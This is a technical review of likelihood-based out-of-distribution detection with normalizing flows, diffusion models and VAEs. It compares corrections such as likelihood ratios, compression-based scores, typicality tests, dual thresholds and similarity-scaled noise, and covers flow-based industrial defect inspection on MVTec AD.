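The dimension around an image can be estimated by counting the directions in which a small change to the code noticeably changes the image. In a test of this account using a flow trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST digits had higher likelihoods than clothing but lower estimated dimensions. Likelihood and dimension together separated the two datasets, although the datasets overlapped on each measure alone.

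For flows, this evidence is not fully independent, because the estimated dimension and the likelihood both use the same Jacobian matrix. If many small changes to the code hardly alter the image, the estimated dimension is low and the volume term is high. Some association between low dimension and high likelihood is therefore built into the method. Kamkari and colleagues also found this association with diffusion models, where they estimate the dimension in a different way.

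Low dimension makes a high density possible but doesn't guarantee it. A dataset consisting of one fixed image of random noise has dimension zero, yet flows give noise very low likelihoods, so something else must determine which low-dimensional data get high densities. For flows, Kamkari and colleagues point to the local features and pixel correlations that Kirichenko and colleagues described. They regard this explanation and the one based on dimension as complementary.

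### Which observations separate the explanations?

All four explanations predict high likelihoods for plain grey images, an inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and no inversion when the two datasets are swapped. The image properties they rely on also tend to change together. Moving an image towards grey lowers its variance, reduces differences between neighbouring pixels and usually makes its file smaller. Averaging pixels over blocks does the same unless the contrast is restored afterwards. The greying test and the experiments with simplified images therefore can't show which of these properties matters.

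The flow trained on FashionMNIST failed to detect Omniglot's handwritten characters, while the diffusion model succeeded. Both models scored essentially the same images, so neither the images' variance nor their complexity can determine the outcome on its own. The bottleneck experiment leads to the same conclusion, because it reversed the ranking of clothing and digits without changing the images or the base distribution.

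Neighbour prediction explains these results better, since it depends on both the images and the network. It also extends naturally to PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones. Co-adaptation can't be a necessary cause, because PixelCNN has no coupling layers. Diffusion models also lack coupling layers, but it is less clear why they favour simple images. Kamkari and colleagues suspect a similar preference for local detail but find no conclusive explanation in earlier work.

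Trained flows often give their own samples much lower likelihoods than real images, which is a problem for all four accounts. In the mixture of a sheet and a needle, for example, generated points have the same densities as real normal data. Kamkari and colleagues offer a possible reason why flows behave differently. Real images of any kind have predictable fine detail, so the parts of the code that describe it may lie unusually close to zero. In a generated image, those parts are random draws with a standard deviation of 1, which lowers the base term.

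Osada and colleagues did not find this in their Glow model, where real CIFAR-10 images had codes of the length expected of random draws. But the two groups used different flows, and a code can have the right overall length even if some of its parts are too small. Measuring the fine-detail parts separately, for real and generated images under the same flow, would show whether the explanation is right. It would leave the question open for diffusion models, which also give their own samples low likelihoods but do not divide the code in this way.

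## Which corrections to the likelihood detect what the likelihood misses?

Several corrections raise the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from below 0.1 to above 0.8, but some of them worsen detection when SVHN is the normal data and CIFAR-10 the anomalies, where the plain likelihood already works. Image models assign higher likelihood to simple images almost regardless of their training data, so each correction has to add information that the likelihood lacks. In the table, p is the density model trained on normal data.

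| Addition | Score | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Background density r | log p(x) − log r(x) | A second model, trained on altered or more general data |
| Final scale of the flow | The part of log p(x) that comes from the last scale | None |
| Compressed size L | −log p(x) in bits per dimension, minus L(x) | A lossless image compressor |
| Ensemble | Mean of log p(x) minus its variance | Several trained models |
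| Several statistics | Density of those statistics | A second, small density model |
| Likelihood regret | Gain in a VAE's bound after refitting the encoder to x | A short training run for every input |
| Typicality | Distance of the average −log p from its usual value | Batches of inputs from one source |
| Local dimension | One threshold on log p(x), another on the dimension | The flow's Jacobian matrix at x |
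| Similarity | log p(x + noise), with more noise for unfamiliar inputs | A pretrained image network and stored training embeddings |

### Ratios to a second model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on DNA from known bacteria and used its likelihood to detect DNA from bacteria discovered later. The likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria.

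Their remedy treats each input as a mixture of background, which familiar and unfamiliar data share, and patterns specific to the normal data. A second model r, with the same architecture as p, learns the background alone. To train it, Ren and colleagues replaced a random share of the letters or pixel values in the training data, usually 10% to 20%, which destroys most of the specific patterns but preserves much of the general composition. The score is log p(x) − log r(x), and a low value indicates an anomaly. Like any density ratio, this score does not depend on how the data are represented.

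Suppose both models learn probabilities of 0.35 each for G and C, and 0.15 each for A and T. Based on letter frequencies alone, an unfamiliar sequence of 100 letters, 80 of them G or C, gets a log-likelihood of −121.9, while a normal sequence of the same length with only 70 gets −130.4. Patterns typical of the known bacteria raise the normal sequence's log-likelihood under p by 6, to −124.4, which is still lower than the unfamiliar sequence's. The background model doesn't capture these patterns, so the log-likelihood ratio is 6 for the normal sequence and 0 for the unfamiliar one, which correctly ranks the normal sequence higher.

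The correction works this neatly only if both models fit the background equally well, which depends on how much of the data one replaces. Ren and colleagues tuned the replacement rate on other anomalies. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, for example, they used greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They also describe tuning on simulated anomalies when no real ones are available.

Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, used a much broader background. They trained one Glow model on the normal data and another on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large, varied collection of small pictures, because Glow models trained on quite different datasets ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96. They also combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image, which carry its fine-scale contrast, with the Fourier phases of another, which carry its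 shapes. The likelihood of the mixture followed the image that supplied the amplitudes, although people would recognise the other image.

The ratio of the two Glow models' densities raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.939. With SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, it rose from 0.983 to 1.000. But the ratio can fail when the two models are of different kinds. When Schirrmeister and colleagues used a PixelCNN++ as the general model for a Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was only 0.166. The PixelCNN++ fits CIFAR-10 photographs much better than Glow does, but its advantage on house numbers is smaller, so dividing by its density lowers the scores of the normal images most. The opposite combination, with a PixelCNN++ for the normal data and a Glow for the general images, reached 0.948. Using the same kind of model for both still gave the best average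 across all their pairs of datasets.

A suitable general dataset may also contain the anomalies one wants to find. In a test on brain scans, one type of magnetic resonance image was normal and three other types were anomalies. The AUROC was 0.533 for the likelihood, 0.683 for the ratio to the Tiny Images model, and 0.783 for the ratio to a model trained on all four types, including the anomalous ones. CIFAR-100 raises a similar concern, since its makers selected its images from the Tiny Images collection.

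This concern is greater when the general images also serve as examples of anomalies during training. Schirrmeister and colleagues added a loss that trains the CIFAR-10 model to assign Tiny Images a lower likelihood than the general model does. The CIFAR-10 model's own likelihood then reached an AUROC of 0.955 against SVHN and 0.849 against CIFAR-100, up from 0.088 and 0.517. The SVHN result is more informative because its house numbers come from a different source than Tiny Images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to reject one narrow dataset, and those flows did not learn to reject others, so the variety of Tiny Images probably matters.

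### Using only the final scale

A flow such as Glow processes an image at several scales, and at the end of each scale except the last it sets part of the code aside. With three scales, the code consists of z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the log-likelihood is a sum of one contribution from each. The contribution of the last scale is

c₃(x) = log p_z(z₃) + log |det ∂z₃/∂h₂|,

where h₂ is what the second scale passes on. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the first two scales dominate the sum and mostly encode fine detail. When they exchanged z₃ between a photograph and a house number and decoded the results, the kind of object followed z₃.

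Using c₃ alone as the score gave an AUROC of 0.929 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to the ratio's 0.939, without needing a second model or extra data. Against CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose only from 0.517 to 0.600. The two CIFAR datasets contain photographs of similar objects, so even the coarse part of the code may contain little that separates them.

### Subtracting the compressed size

A general-purpose image compressor can play the part of the background model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, define the score

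S(x) = −(1/D) log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where D is the number of input values and L(x) is the compressed file size in bits per dimension. A high score indicates an anomaly. A file of a given length corresponds to a probability of 2 to the power of minus that length, so S is again a logarithmic ratio of two densities. The compressor needs no training.

Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns an average of 3.46 bits per dimension to CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 to SVHN. If a compressor needed 5.5 and 4.0 bits per dimension for the same images, subtracting its figures from Glow's would give scores of −2.04 and −1.61, so SVHN would correctly look more anomalous. Serrà and colleagues suggest flagging every input with a positive score, but in this example that threshold would accept both datasets. The threshold works only if the compressor describes unfamiliar images in fewer bits than the flow does.

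With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the corrected score has a reported AUROC of 0.950 for detecting SVHN, compared with 0.083 for the likelihood. But the normal images came from the training set, which the model fits better than new images. In a control that treated CIFAR-10's test images as anomalies, the corrected score gave 0.618, when it should have given 0.5. The 0.736 reported for CIFAR-100 is therefore less impressive than it looks. With PixelCNN++, the control gave 0.514 and CIFAR-100 only 0.535.

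Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the method with held-out normal images, using PNG as the compressor. The table shows their AUROCs for Glow. LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

| Normal data | OOD data | Likelihood | With PNG size subtracted | Ratio to the Tiny Images model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 |
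| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.979 | 0.795 | 1.000 |

Subtracting the PNG size helps when the normal images are complex and does harm when they are simple. *Resultant* gives the reason in a formula. The correction changes the average gap between the two groups by

(average L of normal data) − (average L of OOD data).

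With the compressed sizes assumed above, this is a gain of 1.5 bits per dimension when CIFAR-10 is the normal data and a loss of 1.5 when SVHN is the normal data. A user who doesn't know whether the anomalies will be simpler or more complex than the normal data can't tell whether to expect a gain or a loss. *Resultant* therefore adds a penalty for images that are more complex than the average training image.

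### Several models or several statistics

Averaging five Glow models did not correct the inversion, but log-likelihoods from separately trained models may still vary more for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Choi and colleagues use this variation by training several models and scoring each input by the mean of its log-likelihoods minus their variance. An input therefore scores poorly if its log-likelihoods are low or vary widely between models.

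The score's balance between mean and variance is somewhat arbitrary. Dividing the log-likelihoods of a CIFAR-10 image by its 3,072 dimensions divides the mean by 3,072 but the variance by 3,072², which almost removes the variance from the score. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the performance that Choi and colleagues reported, and they point out that no rigorous argument connects the score to how well a model fits an input.

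Another approach computes several statistics from a single model. Morningstar and colleagues (2021) fit a second density to these statistics and flag inputs whose statistics are unusual together. This can catch images whose likelihood is too high as well as too low. A small version by Osada and colleagues fits a mixture of three Gaussians to the log-density of the code and the compressed size of the image. Because the mixture is fitted to how complex normal images usually are, the method doesn't rely on anomalies being simpler. Kim and Yoon ran it on a residual flow, which they built from invertible residual networks, and obtained AUROCs of 0.892 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.993 for the reverse. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CelebA faces as the anomalies, it scored only 0.405.

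Likelihood regret, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies to VAEs. A VAE's encoder learns to choose good codes for the training data as a whole, so it may choose poor ones for unfamiliar inputs. The regret measures how much an input's bound improves when the encoder is free to adapt to that input alone:

R(x) = max over q of ELBO(x, q) − ELBO(x, q_trained).

The decoder stays fixed. In the earlier example with one-number codes, the trained encoder gave a bound of −2.42 and the ideal one gave −2.27, so the regret is 0.15. A simple image may have a high bound both before and after the refit, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that advantage. The drawback is the extra computation, because each new input needs its own optimisation.

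### Testing whether a batch is typical

The typicality test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Nalisnick and colleagues compute, for a batch of M inputs,

ε̂ = |(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H|,

where H is the model's entropy, which they estimate as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out normal data and take the value that 99% of those batches stay below.

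Larger batches help because averages vary less than single values. Suppose the OOD data have an average log-likelihood 1.5 standard deviations above that of the normal data, with the same spread. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test would detect about 14% of single inputs, 32% of pairs and 98% of batches of ten. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten. With FashionMNIST as the normal data, it flagged 14% of pairs of MNIST digits and every batch of ten.

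Batches are a serious restriction, however, because all the inputs in a batch should come from the same source. One anomaly among 24 normal inputs shifts the average by only a twenty-fifth as much as a whole batch of anomalies. A batch that mixes plain grey images with random noise might even have a typical average. On single images, the results depend on the model. In Kim and Yoon's tests on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.887 with the residual flow but 0.493 with Glow, which is no better than guessing.

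Larger batches do not help when the likelihoods of the two groups coincide, as they do for clothing and NotMNIST letters under a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST. Whatever the batch size, the test flagged only about 1% of batches of letters, no more than its preset false-alarm rate. A kernel test that also compares the images with the training data flagged every batch of ten, so the images contain information that distinguishes the two groups.

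### Thresholds on likelihood and dimension

Kamkari and colleagues turn their explanation of the inversion, that high density can go with hardly any probability where the local intrinsic dimension is low, into a detector. It accepts an input only if both of these conditions hold:

- log p(x) is at least ψ_L, a threshold on the log-likelihood.
- The estimated dimension at x is at least ψ_D, a threshold on the dimension.

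A noisy image fails the likelihood condition, while a house number under a CIFAR-10 model should fail the dimension condition.

For a flow, the estimate starts from the Jacobian matrix of the map from code to image. Its singular values describe how far the image moves per unit change in the code along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The estimated dimension is the number of singular values above a cutoff τ. To choose τ without using anomalies, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the average dimension of the training data by running PCA on small groups of neighbouring images, then adjust τ until the flow's average estimate on 80 training images matches. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.936 with the calibrated τ, compared with about 0.73 with two fixed values.

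They compared their rule with two of the other corrections on the same trained spline flows.

| Normal data | OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio to a perturbed-data model | Compression | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.299 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.666 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.639 | 0.935 | 0.864 |
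| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.302 | 0.771 | 0.987 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.099 | 0.639 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.796 | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.855 |

The dual threshold is the best or joint best on every pair except FashionMNIST against Omniglot, and it is the only correction in the table that never does worse than the likelihood. With SVHN as the normal data, the likelihood is almost perfect, but the ratio is worse than guessing. Researchers often leave these easy pairs out of their comparisons because the likelihood already handles them, so a correction that fails on them can look like an improvement with no downside.

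Faces are still hard to detect among CIFAR-10 photographs, and the best result for any method that uses the flow is 0.655. A diffusion model with the same dual rule reached 0.648, and the normalised autoencoder, which turns its reconstruction error into a density, reached 0.887. Handwritten letters can also be hard to detect among images of clothing, though people can easily tell them apart. With FashionMNIST as the normal data, the dual threshold scored 0.596 against EMNIST, which extends MNIST to letters.

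### How fair is the comparison?

The AUROC of the dual threshold is a best case. A detector with one threshold has a single curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, but with two thresholds, different settings can give the same false-alarm rate and different detection rates. Kamkari and colleagues kept the highest detection rate at each false-alarm rate and computed the area under the resulting curve. Finding that curve requires labelled anomalies, which a user would not have when setting the thresholds.

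This procedure also allows the rule to ignore whichever measurement is unhelpful. If ψ_D is very low, every input passes the dimension condition and the rule reduces to the plain likelihood. If ψ_L is very low, only the dimension counts. The best-case AUROC therefore can't fall below that of the better measurement, apart from small errors in computing it. On the four pairs for which Kamkari and colleagues report the dimension alone, it is exactly as good as the better of the two:

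| Normal data | OOD data | Likelihood | Dimension | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |

On these pairs, the benefit comes from having a suitable measurement for each direction, and there is no sign that combining the measurements adds anything further. This is still valuable to a user who expects anomalies of both kinds. They could set each threshold to reject 2.5% of normal inputs, for a total false-alarm rate of at most 5%. If the dimension scores of normal and anomalous inputs followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.936 would mean detecting about 58% of anomalies with this setting. The best case, which uses the whole 5% for the dimension threshold, would detect about 69%. The published AUROC is therefore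 too optimistic, but setting the thresholds without knowing which kind of anomaly to expect need not reduce detection by much.

Kamkari and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. They found no official version of the compression method, so they wrote their own and let it use the shortest of several compressed files. They gave each correction a weight and reported results for the best weight. A weight of zero would have restored the plain likelihood, with its AUROC of 0.987 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, so they can't have chosen the weight freely for each pair. The dual rule could switch off its correction where it did harm, which its competitors apparently could not do.

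The low figures for the likelihood ratio are also doubtful. Kamkari and colleagues repeated the comparison with images generated by the flow in place of the real normal images. The ratio's AUROCs on all four colour pairs are the same to three decimal places in both comparisons, while those of the other methods change, so one set of the ratio's figures was probably copied by mistake.

Kim and Yoon reran the same two corrections on the residual flow and Glow, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on the network and the implementation.

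| Normal data, OOD data | Score | Spline flow, Kamkari and colleagues | Residual flow, Kim and Yoon | Glow, Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Likelihood | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.081 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Ratio | 0.299 | 0.851 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Compression | 0.835 | 0.794 | 0.872 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Likelihood | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Ratio | 0.302 | 0.964 | 0.108 |
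| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Compression | 0.771 | 0.991 | 0.527 |

The corrections behave differently across the three flows, even though the likelihood itself behaves almost identically in all of them. On the hard pair, the ratio works well in both of Kim and Yoon's flows, and Schirrmeister and colleagues report that Ren and colleagues obtained 0.931 with PixelCNN++. On the easy pair, the ratio does little harm with the residual flow but severe harm with Glow. Anyone who adopts a published correction should therefore retest it with their own model, in both directions.

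### Noise scaled by similarity

Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), builds on the finding that adding noise to house numbers removes their likelihood advantage. SPEM adds more noise to inputs that look less like the training data, because a detector can't add noise only to anomalies when the anomalies haven't been identified yet.

To measure similarity, SPEM uses ResNet-152, an image network that has already learned from the large ImageNet collection and needs no further training. It converts each training image into an embedding, a list of features, and stores these lists. For a new image x, it finds the stored embedding that points in the most similar direction. If λ is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, the noise has standard deviation

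σ = α(1 − λ),

with α = 0.4 in the main tests. An image with λ = 0.95 gets noise of 0.02 and one with λ = 0.7 gets 0.12, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The score is the flow's log-likelihood for the noisy image.

Kim and Yoon also tested a variant in which the flow receives only noise, without the image. The size of the noise depends on the similarity, with α = 0.1. The table shows AUROCs for the residual flow on all ten of their dataset pairs. The last column uses λ directly as the score, without a flow.

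| Normal data | OOD data | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
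| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM improves on the likelihood for every pair, including CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where no correction in the earlier comparison scored above 0.655. But similarity alone does at least as well as SPEM on nine of the ten pairs, and on the tenth SPEM leads by only 0.0003. Kim and Yoon argue that the relevant comparison is with the raw likelihood, because the other flow-based methods do not use a pretrained network. They don't claim that SPEM beats similarity.

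They find it striking that noise without any image content can work so well, and conclude that entropy matters more to the likelihood than what an image shows. For detection, a simpler reading is that the score is essentially λ again, with a small error. In the noise-only variant, the flow's input carries no information about the image except the size of the noise, which depends only on λ, and flows give larger noise a lower likelihood.

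With a standard normal model in 3,072 dimensions, for instance, the log-likelihood of the noise is a constant minus half its squared length. The squared length is 3,072σ² on average and varies by about 2.6%, so σ can be estimated from a single draw to within about 1.3%. This is consistent with the table, where the noise-only variant equals the similarity score or falls just short of it on every pair. The noise-only variant's success is evidence about the embeddings, not about whether the flow has learned to recognise normal images.

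In SPEM itself, the flow does receive the image, so it could add information. Kim and Yoon tested this by replacing the real similarities with random numbers that separate the two groups only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.76. With SVHN as the normal data, SPEM then scored 0.816 against CIFAR-10, 0.819 against CIFAR-100 and 0.785 against CelebA. These scores are all above 0.76, so the flow adds some information when the similarities are weak. But on clean images, the likelihood of the same kind of flow scores at least 0.995 on all three pairs, so the added noise removed most of the information the flow could have added.

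Another test used MNIST digits as the normal data and 15 kinds of corrupted digits as the anomalies. Here the similarities were real. Compared with similarity alone, SPEM gained at most 0.009, on digits with altered brightness, and lost at most 0.020, on digits with altered size. Both methods scored above 0.95 on fog, blur and most other corruptions, but only about 0.62 on rotated digits.

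## Does likelihood work better on extracted features and tables than on pixels?

Likelihood usually detects anomalies better on extracted features and on tables than on pixels, but with features the result depends heavily on the network that extracts them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one set of RealNVP flows on the pixels of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN, and another on 1,792-feature embeddings of the same images from EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC of the likelihood.

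| Normal data | OOD data | Flow on pixels | Flow on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The inversion disappears with embeddings, although house numbers remain fairly hard to detect among CIFAR-10 photographs. The smaller number of dimensions can't explain much of the improvement, because an embedding still has more than half as many values as an image. The architecture may explain part of it, since the flows for pixels used convolutional networks and those for embeddings used fully connected ones.

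The features probably matter most. A flow on pixels can give almost any smooth image a high likelihood by predicting each pixel from its neighbours. An embedding has no neighbouring pixels, and its features helped EfficientNet tell objects apart. The flow therefore benefits from ImageNet's labels, which the normal data don't contain.

The AUROC of 0.733 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is still low for embeddings. Kim and Yoon's similarity score, which compares ResNet-152 embeddings with those of the training images, reached 0.995 on the same pair. The two networks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a density model can miss differences that a simpler score detects.

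### How much depends on the encoder

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, tested likelihood on the features, or embeddings, from many pretrained encoders. For each encoder, they trained a diffusion model on the embeddings of normal images, then computed log-likelihoods with the equivalent continuous-time flow. This takes little compute because embeddings are small. Training took about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the model scored 1,500 embeddings per second.

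The normal data were the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K. The anomalies came from four other collections: varied photographs (OpenImage-O), textures, nature photographs (iNaturalist) and images close to the normal ones (ImageNet-O). Ding and colleagues compared likelihood with two scores that also need no labels for the normal data. One is an embedding's distance to its nearest neighbours among the normal embeddings. The other, called Residual, measures how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions in which normal embeddings vary. The table gives the average AUROC over the four collections.

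| Encoder | Trained with labels? | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Yes | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| Swin | Yes | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| ResNet50d | Yes | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.870 |
| DeiT | Yes | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| RepVGG | Yes | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.842 |
| BiT | Yes | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.841 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| DINO | No | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
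| MAE | No | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

The choice of encoder matters far more than the choice of score. Likelihood is clearly the best score with ViT and about equal to nearest neighbours with DINOv2, but at least one other score does better with each of the other seven encoders. Likelihood is weakest relative to the other scores with the convolutional networks ResNet50d, RepVGG and BiT. Ding and colleagues suggest that these networks' embeddings, which have 2,048 or more features, may need a larger diffusion model.

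ViT, DeiT and MAE share the same architecture, so the differences between them must come from training. MAE was trained to fill in hidden patches of images, which may reward tracking colour and texture more than recognising objects. On its embeddings, the AUROC for iNaturalist was 0.414 with likelihood, 0.425 with Residual and 0.480 with nearest neighbours. All three are below 0.5, which means the methods tend to rank anomalies as more normal than the normal images, so the problem is mainly the features and not likelihood.

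A detector with a good average score can still miss many anomalies. With ViT, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images also accepts 23% of the anomalies on average, from 4% for iNaturalist to 40% for ImageNet-O. The encoder was trained on ImageNet-21K, which is much larger than ImageNet-1K, so it may already have learned to recognise some of the things that count as anomalies here. Giving the diffusion model the encoder's predicted class raised the average AUROC to 0.964, just above the 0.962 of the best rival method that uses labels.

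Results on medical images also depend on the encoder. Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models on images of healthy tissue and tested whether they flagged tumours. The AUROC was 0.894 with Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Nearest neighbours scored 0.884 and 0.608 with the same encoders.

On DINOv2 embeddings, diffusion models that fitted held-out normal data better also detected anomalies better. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on pixels, where a poorer copy of a Glow model was the better detector. If the DINOv2 result holds for other encoders, users could choose a model's settings by its fit to normal data, without any anomalies.

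### Finding defects in manufactured products

Manufacturers want to know where a product is damaged as well as whether it is, so a single embedding per image isn't enough. Inspection systems instead fit a flow to a feature map, a grid with a list of features at each position. An early example, *CFLOW-AD* (Gudovskiy, Ishizaka and Kozuka, 2021), uses a pretrained encoder followed by flows that estimate the likelihood of the encoder's features at several scales. *A Survey on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Industrial Images* (2022) remarked that flows had still received little attention for this purpose.

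The system that Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *FastFlow*, proposed works in four steps:

1. A pretrained image transformer called CaiT, whose weights stay fixed, turns a photograph of 448 × 448 pixels into a feature map of 28 × 28 positions.
2. A flow maps these features to a grid of the same size. It trains only on photographs of undamaged products and learns to make their features follow a standard normal distribution.
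3. Each position gets a score based on how likely its mapped features are. Features far from zero have a low likelihood and suggest a defect.
4. Interpolation enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph, which gives a defect map.

The flow's coupling layers split the features by channel and compute their shifts and scales with small convolutions. Earlier flows often flattened the grid into one long list, discarding the information about which positions were next to each other. Convolutions preserve the layout and let each position's score depend on its surroundings.

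The usual test is MVTec AD, which has 5,354 photographs of 15 types of product, including screws, pills, leather and carpet. Yu and colleagues used a separate flow for each type and report a mean AUROC of 0.994 for detecting defective images and 0.985 for locating defective pixels. The flows missed a few small, faint defects and raised false alarms over hair and dirt in the background. Some other apparent false alarms were real defects that the labellers had overlooked.

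A high pixel-level AUROC can be misleading because large defects contribute many more pixels than small ones. *U-Flow* (Tailanian, Pardo and Musé, 2022) reports that FastFlow has a pixel-level AUROC of 0.994 on screws, but scores only 0.670 on a measure that gives small and large defects equal weight.

U-Flow itself processes several feature maps, from coarse to fine, in one connected flow. FastFlow uses a separate flow for each map when its encoder supplies several. At each position, U-Flow computes

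score = 1 − average over scales of exp(−m/2),

where m is the mean of the squared flow outputs at that position and scale. If the flow fits well, m is about 1 for normal features, and the score is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.39. If m is 3 at every scale, the score rises to 0.78. The true density under the base distribution would use the sum of the squares instead of their mean. With 100 outputs per position, that would turn e^(−0.5) into e^(−50), and with many more outputs the values would become too small for a computer to represent. The score also leaves out the volume term. Tailanian and colleagues accept that it has no exact probabilistic meaning, but their pixel-level AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.987, slightly above those of FastFlow and CFLOW-AD.

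U-Flow can also set a threshold without any defective examples. If its outputs for defect-free images are independent standard normal values, one can compute the probability p that a single position reaches a given score by chance. The probability that all r positions in a region reach it is then p^r. U-Flow multiplies p^r by the number of connected regions that could exist in the image to estimate the expected number of false alarms. By default, it flags a region when this estimate is below one.

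This is a strict test because even a small grid has a huge number of possible regions. By U-Flow's formula, a 28 × 28 grid has about 10^477. Suppose each position has 100 outputs and every position in a region has an m of 2, twice the normal value. By U-Flow's estimate, the probability of an m this high at one position is about one in 4.6 million, so U-Flow flags the region only if it contains at least 72 positions. With 400 outputs per position, 18 positions would be enough.

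### One flow for many products

A factory that makes many products would prefer to train one model for all of them, but ordinary flows are less accurate when trained this way. *VQ-Flow* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that MSFlow, an earlier inspection flow, has a mean image-level AUROC of 0.997 on MVTec AD with a separate model for each product, but 0.973 with one model for all 15.

VQ-Flow groups images without using product labels. It learns 32 prototypes, which are typical feature lists, and assigns each image to the nearest one. The prototype sets the mean and variance of the flow's base distribution, so each group has its own bell curve. VQ-Flow also stores 512 typical local patterns at each scale and gives the flow the ones that best match the image. A single model reached an image-level AUROC of 0.995 and a pixel-level AUROC of 0.983.

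The fixed list of prototypes was essential. When Zhou and colleagues instead let the base distribution depend directly on an image's features, the image-level AUROC dropped to 0.535, probably because the distribution could then shift to fit any image, including a defective one. With prototypes, it can only move to one of 32 positions.

### Why inspection is an easier task

A damaged screw looks like an undamaged one almost everywhere, so the plain background raises the likelihood of both images equally. The flow only has to detect a small area that is unlike anything in the training images. When a flow has to separate photographs of animals from pictures of house numbers, the overall simplicity of an image can outweigh everything else. The normal data in defect detection are also narrow, often just one product. Exact alignment seems less important, since FastFlow still had an image-level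 AUROC of 0.992 after Yu and colleagues randomly shifted, rotated and zoomed the test images.

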